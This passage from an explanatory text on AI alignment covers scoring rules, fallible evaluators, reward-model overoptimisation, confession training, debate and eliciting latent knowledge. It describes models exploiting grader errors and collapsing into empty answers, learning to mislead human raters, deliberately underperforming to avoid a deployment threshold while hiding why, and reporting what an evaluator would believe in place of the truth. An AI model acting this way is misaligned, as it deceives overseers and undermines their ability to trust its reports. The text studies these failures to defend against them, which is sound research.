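The last result occurred because the model had a strong tendency to make its confidences add up to 1, as if one of its three answers had to be right, when usually none was. The reward penalised this, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, and the model evidently gave confidences with a low total too rarely for training to make them more common.

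### Letting events supply the answer

All of this training relies on an answer key that somebody has already written, but forecasting doesn't need one. The model states the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and x is known once that date arrives. Nobody has to judge the answer or know more than the model does. Turtel and colleagues took this approach in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), and Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) is more recent work on forecasting with language models.

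Forecasting also removes the main difficulty of RLCR. The question fixes the event, so the model cannot lower p by giving a worse answer, and the Brier loss alone is a safe reward, as it was for the weather. (A model that could influence the event would be another matter, which a later section takes up.)

Rewarding stated confidence gives a noisy training signal. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance and the model says so. If the event does not happen, the model's loss is 0.49, whereas saying 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.25. The honest answer is better only on average, and by just 0.04 per question, so the model needs many questions to learn the difference. The usual version of the training algorithm can also distort even a proper reward, because it divides rewards by how much they vary among the model's replies to a question. Damani and colleagues left out this step, following Turtel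 and colleagues.

Trainers can avoid some of the waiting by using events that happened after the model's training data ends, as long as nothing the model reads reveals the outcome. This helps the company only to a limited extent. It could score the model on whether an attacker will break into the program within a year, and it would know the outcome by the end of that year, but this is a different question from whether the program contains a flaw.

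## What a model learns to report when its evaluator is weaker

Eventually the company runs out of old programs with known flaws and has to score the model on new ones. It hires a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of flaws and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of clean programs. The reviewer is a decent programmer but understands the code less well than the model does. The scoring rule now compares the model's reports with the reviewer's verdicts instead of the truth.

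### Scoring against a fallible label

Let z be 1 if the reviewer declares a flaw and 0 if not. A model that believes in the flaw with probability q expects the reviewer to declare one with probability

0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.5q.

Since the Brier rule now rewards the model for reporting the probability of the verdict, the best report for a belief q is 0.2 + 0.5q. For a belief of 0.9, this is 0.65, which has an expected loss of about 0.23, compared with 0.29 for honestly reporting 0.9. The best report is always between 0.2 and 0.7, even when the model is certain.

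This would do little harm if the company knew the error rates, because it could subtract 0.2 from every report and divide by 0.5 to recover the model's belief. Yes-or-no answers are harder to correct. If the model scores 1 for agreeing with the reviewer and 0 otherwise, it should say "flaw" only when 0.2 + 0.5q is above one half, which happens when its belief q is above 0.6. A model that gives the flaw a probability of 0.55 does better to answer "no flaw", and the company cannot tell that answer from an honest one. RLCR has the same weakness, because when x is the reviewer's approval, the answer most likely to be approved has the highest expected score.

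### Correcting for known errors

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, build the correction into the score, so that the model can simply report its belief. Write S(r, 1) for the ordinary score of a report r when the flaw exists and S(r, 0) for the score when it does not. Let e₁ be the share of flaws the reviewer misses (0.3) and e₀ the share of clean programs that set off a false alarm (0.2). The corrected score is

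- if the reviewer declares a flaw: [(1 − e₀)·S(r, 1) − e₁·S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
- if the reviewer declares none: [(1 − e₁)·S(r, 0) − e₀·S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

With this reviewer's numbers, the two lines become 1.6·S(r, 1) − 0.6·S(r, 0) and 1.4·S(r, 0) − 0.4·S(r, 1). If the flaw exists, the model gets the first score 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The S(r, 0) terms cancel, since 0.7 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 1.4 are both 0.42, leaving exactly S(r, 1). The same calculation for a clean program gives S(r, 0). On average, then, the model gets the score it would have received from someone who knew the truth.

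The table applies this to the Brier loss for a model with a belief of 0.9.

| Report | Loss if reviewer declares a flaw | Loss if reviewer declares none | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 1.13 | **0.09** |
| 1 | −0.60 | 1.40 | 0.10 |

The expected loss is again 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.10 for reporting 1, as it was when the company could check the code itself, so the honest report of 0.9 is once more optimal.

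The correction makes the score much noisier. For an honest report of 0.9, the standard deviation of the loss rises from 0.24 to 0.76, so the company needs about ten times as many questions to get an equally precise average. Liu and colleagues show that the variance grows with the inverse square of 1 − e₁ − e₀, which is the evaluator's rate of catching flaws minus its rate of false alarms. This difference is 0.5 here, and it is zero for an evaluator who guesses.

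The company also has to know the error rates. If it thinks the reviewer catches 80 per cent of flaws but the real figure is 70 per cent, a model with a belief of 0.9 does best by reporting 0.75. The company could measure the rates on old programs, but Liu and colleagues also give a way to estimate them from how often several people agree, without an answer key.

Suppose 40 per cent of programs have a flaw and three equally good reviewers judge each one independently. Each reviewer reports a flaw in 40 per cent of programs, any given pair both report one in 22 per cent, and all three do in 14.2 per cent. These frequencies give three equations in three unknowns (the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of flawed programs), and solving them gives a catch rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. The only other fact the company needs is whether more or fewer than half of all programs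 are flawed. Without it, the company could not tell honest reviewers from reviewers who all said the opposite of what they thought.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of real human forecasts, and it assessed forecasters' true accuracy better than the other methods they tried that work without knowing the outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the method's use for forecasts of whether published studies would replicate.

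### When the model knows what the evaluator will miss

The proof also requires that, given the truth about the program, the reviewer's verdict be independent of what the model knows. The model may know more about the code than the reviewer does, but it must not know where the reviewer goes wrong.

A capable model could easily break this condition. Suppose the 30 per cent of flaws that the reviewer misses are all of one kind, say errors in how two processes share memory, and the model has learned this. For a particular program, it assigns probability 0.9 to such an error and 0.1 to the program being clean. The reviewer will declare a flaw only by false alarm, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Under the corrected Brier loss, the honest report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.10, while a report of 0, which predicts the reviewer's mistake, has a lower expected loss of −0.36.

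The correction increases the penalty for reporting honestly rather than reporting 0 from 0.77 to 1.46, because the formula divides by 0.5 and so magnifies whatever the verdicts contain. The distortion can also make reports too high. If the model sees a flaw of a kind the reviewer always catches, its best report at a belief of 0.9 is 1.

Liu and colleagues note that when respondents can use such "side information" to coordinate their reports, no scheme without access to the truth can elicit honest predictions. The next section covers related impossibility theorems for AI systems.

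Estimating error rates from agreement fails in the same circumstances. If all three reviewers miss the memory errors and catch everything else, they agree far more often than independent reviewers would. The equations then return a catch rate of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, so reviewers who share a blind spot appear to catch almost every error. Using AI models as reviewers does not obviously help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges made such similar errors that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

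A judge's error rates also change as the model it evaluates improves. In another study from the survey, a model judge without an answer key rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. A company that measured its judge's error rates on an older, weaker model would therefore apply the wrong correction to a newer one.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

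These calculations assume that the model works out which report will score best, but training only makes well-rewarded answers more frequent. A model can learn surprisingly well from a bad grader if the grader's errors are random.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse training on right-or-wrong rewards from a faulty grader. The direction of learning depends on the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If this difference is positive, good answers become more common. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. In their experiments on Python programming with artificial errors, accuracy switched from rising to falling at about zero. Suppose the company rewards the model for writing programs that the reviewer passes. If the reviewer passes 80 per cent of clean programs and 30 per cent of flawed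 ones, the difference is 0.5, well above zero. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers to mathematics problems and approved 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, which also gives a difference of about 0.5.

In theory, random errors only slow learning down. In practice they cost something, though often not much:

- Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics test when researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent when they reversed none. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, collapsed at 30 per cent.
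- In the programming experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a grader that rejected 30 per cent of good programs and accepted 15 per cent of bad ones led to a peak score of 0.893. With 5 per cent errors of both kinds the peak was 0.892. Each figure comes from a single random seed.

A strong model can even end up more accurate than the labels it learned from, which a later section covers.

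Errors that the model can learn to cause are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model's success rate after training was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct grader. When the grader made this mistake only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In a separate study with a model as judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved.

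The company's reviewer could produce the same result without a magic word. Suppose again that the reviewer passes every program with a memory error and catches every other flaw. It passes only 80 per cent of clean programs, so training favours memory errors over clean code. The overall difference of 0.5 does not reveal this, because it averages over the flawed programs the model writes at the start, most of which the reviewer catches. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how common the error is, and add that researchers have tested most fixes against only one kind of error.

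### How a reward model learns from preferences

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, as people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark. To turn comparisons into marks, developers commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward R and that a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability

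1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β)),

where β is larger the more erratic the raters are. With β at 1, equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters actually made. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is the logarithmic scoring rule again, with the rater's choice as the reference. Because this rule is strictly proper, a reward model trained on enough data learns the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. Suppose four in five raters prefer a fluent explanation of why some code has no flaw to a correct warning about a memory error in it. The reward model that best fits their choices gives the reassuring answer a reward 1.39 higher than the warning. This reward model predicts the raters' choices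 accurately, so a language model trained with it will learn to give the reassuring answer.

### Why pushing on the score finds its errors

Real reward models also make mistakes of their own, because they are trained on only a small sample of judgements. Those mistakes may look harmless on typical answers, but they matter once a developer picks answers for their high scores, since an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

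Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the simplest version of this argument. Let the score be the true quality plus independent random noise, both with a bell-shaped distribution. Among answers with a given score, the expected share of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the variances are equal, half of every improvement in the score reflects an improvement in true quality. More selection therefore always raises true quality a little in this model.

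Quality can fall only if the reward model badly overrates some rare kind of answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The original model gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has this feature, with a value of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

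The reward ranks the better of the two common answers higher, so a developer who checked typical answers would be satisfied. Moderate training makes the first answer more common and raises average acceptability from 0.74 to about 0.82. (Each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is 0.1.) After training five times as hard, the model gives the third answer 86 per cent of the time, and average acceptability drops to 0.47.

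### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They used the gold model to label about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

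The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the one above). The quantity d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so four times the best amount of divergence wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted it to data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d.

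Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher peaks. A penalty on divergence, which developers often use as a safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early. The models were all versions of GPT-3 and are long obsolete, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation has persisted across model sizes and in newer training methods, including ones that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

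Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat answers as having independent, bell-shaped true rewards with standard deviation σ and prove that the gain over the original model is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand. This explains why gains first grow with the square root of divergence and then stop. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation only risks chasing the reward model's errors.

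Extra data helps little because of the logarithm. If every answer is relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by a little over a third. The proportional rise is larger when fewer answers are relevant, but even with p at 0.01, the same 500-fold increase does not quite double the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues tested the law over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. When they added enough noise to make about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking, the fit fell to around 95 per cent.

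In both sets of experiments, the gold model is right by definition, but raters can be wrong. More comparisons bring the proxy reward model closer to the raters' judgements, so if the raters overlook memory errors, no number of comparisons will teach it to penalise those errors.

### Whether models learn to mislead their raters

A reward model's private mistakes are often easy for people to spot, because the resulting answers look strange. It would be worse if training found the weaknesses of the people themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to test whether ordinary training does this by accident. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against a preference-based reward model.)

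Wen and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answer. They trained two versions of it, each with a different reward model. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the human evaluators checked code. Thirty-five paid readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew the right verdicts, so they could count the evaluators' errors.

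| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the models' outputs, but correctness barely changed. The story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong, and the evaluators spent slightly longer on it than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less.

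In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticise the story results. They checked the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases was too little to determine the answer, so it could hardly learn anything except how to sound right. When they reran the setting with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

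*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team says that many developers do cut texts short, and that the team withheld the story on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The critique weakens the claim that standard training misleads people by default. However, its experiments cover only one of the three settings, it includes no human study, and it says it would be somewhat surprising if the shortened prompts explained most of the programming result. The story experiment still provides evidence about the narrower case in which an evaluator cannot check the answer at all. The company is in that position whenever an answer has a kind of flaw that its reviewer cannot see. Gupta and Joshi cite a more recent study with evidence that models learn what looks right. In that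 study, a reward model graded individual steps of reasoning, and 43 per cent of the trained model's gain in reward disappeared when researchers reworded its answers.

### A separate reward for confessing

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, December 2025) proposes leaving the flawed reward in place and adding a second one. After answering as usual, the model is asked for a *confession*, a report of what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts the model has. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a trick.

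*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why confessions might be honest even if the same judge grades both the answer and the confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving it and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task. In the confession, the model could try to fool the judge again and succeed half the time. It could instead show exactly how it cheated, and a judge will usually accept a confession that it can check. If that works more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward, so even a judge that is easy to fool can reward honest confessions, as long as the truth is easier to establish than the lie.

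One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count was. As training went on, the judge got worse at noticing failures in the answers. But the model's confessions, graded by the same judge, became more accurate and ended close to 100 per cent.

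In a later run with improved training, Barak and colleagues tested confessions on kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to name the failure outright instead of saying it was unsure. But training made the model less likely to confess fully in one test, where it was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In most of these cases it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

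Confessions work best for failures the model knows about and can demonstrate. Barak and colleagues found that models confessed less reliably when they had failed because they were confused. They also point out that a model may answer the developer's questions honestly but leave out anything the developer didn't think to ask about.

A model's claim to have done nothing wrong is as hard to check as its original answer. Suppose the model has told the company "no flaw" while believing there is one, and in its confession it can either admit this or say that all is well. The ordinary reviewer misses 30 per cent of flaws, so a false "all is well" succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. Admitting the flaw is rewarded more often if the reviewer can confirm it more than 30 per cent of the time once the model points to it, which seems likely. But if the flaw is a memory error, the false claim always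 succeeds, so an admission can at best be rewarded equally often. The model therefore has the least incentive to confess the flaws that the company is least able to find.

### Debate before a weak judge

Confession relies on the model to point out its own errors, while *debate* gives that job to another model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of that model acts as a critic and can agree or disagree. A weaker model then reads the exchange and judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge hears only from the proposer.

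The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem itself.

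| Strong model and judge | Tasks | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
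| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero. In both pairs, the critic was no better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability. The gain for the first pair also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

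Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while rejecting right ones about as often as before. Wrongful approvals are the more important error to reduce, since a model in training can learn to exploit them. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides rebut each other added no measurable benefit, and a second advocate for the proposer, tested on the two Qwen pairs, did not match debate. A company could therefore get most of the improvement by asking a strong model for one independent critique and showing it to the reviewer.

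Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the resulting labels. Their critics were not rewarded for persuading the judge, and a critic trained for that reward might learn to invent flaws in clean programs or omit flaws the judge would not believe. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, so they may share blind spots, as the three reviewers did.

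## Honest answers versus predictions of the evaluator

The company's reviewer rarely makes mistakes on short, simple programs. The company could therefore train the model only on programs where the reviewer's verdict is certain to be right, and hope that the model keeps answering honestly about the rest. But on the training programs, a model that gives whatever answer the reviewer would give earns the same reward as one that answers honestly.

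### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by choosing sequences of actions too complicated for the owner to follow. Its core is a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show under a given plan. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out plans that they would approve.

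Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks perfect. The predictor could hardly predict that video without also predicting the tampering, so it contains information that never reaches the owner. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting such information out of the model, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

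The obvious approach is to attach a second output, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People reward it for correct answers about scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened. Two very different reporters fit all of that data:

- The honest reporter looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and translates it into human terms.
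- The *evaluation simulator* looks only at the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that. (Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator.)

A model that answers honestly and a simulator, which predicts the evaluator's answer, agree on every scene that people judge correctly. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), they disagree when a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. If the people who label the training scenes make mistakes that a model can predict, the simulator scores higher than the honest model because it copies those mistakes.

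### Labels from someone who knows more

One response is to find labels that the simulator would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the scene herself. The company could do the same by paying a programmer to plant flaws that the reviewer would miss. A model that predicts the reviewer would then lose reward.

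*Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona inside a model to report honestly, relies on the same principle. If someone who sees only the model's output could have written the training data, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that person. The data therefore comes from another model that is also given the hidden instructions behind each response, so it can identify which responses came from biased instructions.

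Planted flaws expose a model that simulates this particular reviewer, but not one that simulates a better-informed human. Suppose people could think of a hundred kinds of software flaw. A model that checks for all hundred, as an ideally thorough human would, would identify every planted flaw but would not report a flaw that no human would understand. It would still be a large improvement for the company, since other programmers know about many of the flaws its reviewer misses.

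Christiano and colleagues then consider AI assistants that teach the labellers what the model knows. Even if the assistants are honest, acquiring knowledge by training a network to predict may take much less compute than any process that ends in human understanding, so people could know less than the model for the same computing budget. As a last resort, people might adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so they could no longer use the concept to label anything.

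### Friedl and colleagues' theorems

Friedl and colleagues formalize the thought experiment using *causal influence diagrams*, which are networks of variables in which arrows show what affects what. The variables can be facts about the world, decisions or rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker sees that variable.

One of their examples is close to the company's case. A model sees some code and gives an answer, D, about whether it is correct. The true answer is Y. A human engineer forms a verdict, E, and the model receives a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. The engineer can observe Y when the code is easy but has to guess it when the code has subtle failures.

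The analysis uses two diagrams, one of how the world works and one of how the model represents it. An honest answer is the most probable value of Y according to the second diagram, given what the model has observed. The model is honest only if all its answers are honest under every change in circumstances. Friedl and colleagues call a model *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each such change. Building on work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, they show that, in almost all suitable environments, a capable enough model must have a nearly accurate picture of the world. If its observations also determine the true answers, its answers are honest exactly when they are true.

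Rewarding truth also rewards honesty. But Theorem 5.1 shows that every robustly capable model is dishonest if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* in training, which means that, given the information available to the model, the most probable verdict sometimes differs from the most probable truth. The model is rewarded for matching the verdict, so when the two differ, the optimal answer is the one the model does not believe.

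Even random mistakes can be learnable. The company's original reviewer erred purely at random, yet a model that gave a flaw a probability of 0.55 did better to answer "no flaw". If the reviewer had missed flaws and flagged sound code at the same rate, and that rate was below one half, the model's best guess about the code would always have matched its best guess about the verdict.

Theorem 5.1 counts a model as dishonest if it answers dishonestly about one kind of program, even when it is honest about everything else, so its conclusion is weaker than "every capable model lies". The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, but real training on noisy verdicts often produces a less exact policy, which is sometimes more truthful.

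Theorem 5.2 deals with the company's new plan, in which the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code. On the training programs, saying what is true and saying what the engineer would conclude lead to exactly the same answers. A model that understands code perfectly but always says what the engineer would conclude therefore gets full marks in training and gives false answers about the subtle failures. If the training method doesn't distinguish between models that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

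A proper scoring rule doesn't help distinguish an honest model from an evaluation simulator. The engineer's verdict is always correct on the training programs, so the probability of a flaw equals the probability that the engineer declares one. Both models therefore report the same probabilities and get the same Brier loss.

### Indifference

Theorem 5.2 depends largely on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The conclusion that such a method may produce the simulator therefore comes close to restating the premise. The theorem's substantive point is that feedback on the training questions cannot distinguish the two models, so any preference for honesty must come from another source.

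The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest model with certainty. But a training method that looks only at behaviour can still favour one of two models that behave identically, because some patterns are easier for a neural network to learn. The theorem would not apply to a developer who knew that honesty was the easier pattern. The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce a simulator, and would hold whether that happened half the time or once in a million runs.

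Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would make training prefer the honest reporter. Most of these penalties depend on how the reporter computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for new ideas, include a further proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The table gives the reasoning for each of six proposals and a case in which it would fail.

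| What training penalises | Why this should count against the simulator | How the simulator could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the honest reporter needs only a dictionary | If the predictor is vast, the dictionary may be longer than the model of a human |
| Computing time | It has to reason about each scene afresh, while the honest reporter looks up the answer | Human-style reasoning may be quick, and looking things up in a vast predictor slow |
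| Use of late steps in the prediction | It needs the finished video, while the honest reporter needs only the diamond's location | After a thief has fixed the camera, it may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether one will happen |
| Working with many predictors | It needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that produces one | It can memorise the correct predictor and talk nonsense when attached to any other |
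| Inconsistent answers across scenes | It reports tampering in one scene but not in a near-identical one where people would miss it | It can predict which stories people would find consistent |
| Predictable answers | It gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same | It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random variation |

Christiano and colleagues present these failures as conceivable and do not claim that they are likely. They reject a method if they find any case that defeats it, because they want one that would still work for systems far more capable than people. They admit that the example behind the first row, a predictor that models the world at ever lower levels of physics, is not particularly realistic. They were most hopeful about penalising computing time, because an honest reporter can reuse the hard reasoning that the predictor has already done.

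Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that this worst-case version has a solution. The contest drew 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes, and by April 2022 Xu put the chance at about a third, as Astral Codex Ten reports. Neither probability is an estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong. A later section covers experiments on whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

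### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that training can favor either honest answers or predictions of the evaluator, depending on which is simpler to learn. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a model that already has a clear concept of correct code may find it simpler to learn "report whether the code is correct" than to learn one engineer's scattered errors. But the same tendency works against honesty when a simple rule predicts the evaluator's errors. For example, a model easily learns to flatter people because "agree with the user" is such a simple rule.

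The proposed remedy is to describe the evaluator in every training prompt, then describe an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. The company might label some training verdicts "ten minutes by a junior programmer" and others "a week by a security team", then ask the model in use for the answer a perfect reviewer would approve.

In one small experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Disagreeing with a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. After training with accurate descriptions of the evaluator, the model received a prompt describing one who could not be swayed at all. Its rate of false agreement was 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions, and its accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with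 51.5 per cent. These figures are averages over nine training runs; the model learned to use the description in six of them and stayed as sycophantic as before in the other three.

The task was also easier than the company's. For the stricter evaluators in the training range, honest disagreement already scored higher than flattery, so the model only had to extend a pattern that training had rewarded. If every reviewer the company can hire misses memory errors, no label in the training data rewards the model for reporting one. "What a perfect reviewer would approve" could then mean either the truth or the verdict of an extremely diligent person who still misses memory errors.

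### Looking inside the model

A developer can also use the model's internal activations, as well as its behaviour. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, an early experiment, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A linear readout from the middle of the network usually revealed the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

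This shows that a model can give a false answer while the true one remains readable inside it. However, these models had to answer correctly whenever "Bob" was absent, so representing the truth was useful. A readout also has to be trained. If researchers train it on questions that people can answer, an internal signal for "people would believe this" fits the labels as well as a signal for "this is true", so the original ambiguity returns and the readout could track either one. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the related problem of distinguishing a system's beliefs from everything else it represents.

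Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a different objection, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. He thinks a system might suddenly become much more capable and invent new concepts. A reporter trained on the old concepts would then probably stop working just when people needed it most. If the reporter also became much more capable, people would have to find a way to keep it honest too. This objection is weaker if capabilities grow gradually, since developers could retrain the reporter along the way.

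### A predictor without goals

Another proposal removes the evaluator from training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced *Scientist AI*, a system without goals that outputs only its best estimates of probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

The method starts by entering direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements into the training data as facts. It enters nearly everything else as a record that someone made a claim. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The data records the company's statement, and the system has to judge separately whether the product is safe.

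In the running example, the data might contain "the reviewer wrote on 3 March that this program has no flaw". To explain this record, the system has to assign probabilities to the bare statement "this program has no flaw" and to other possible causes, such as the reviewer's carelessness. Users then ask about the bare statement, because asking what a reviewer would write would get them a prediction of the reviewer.

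Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. The training objective reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the probability that Bayesian inference gives from the data and a broad set of starting assumptions, so pleasing a reviewer does not improve the system's score.

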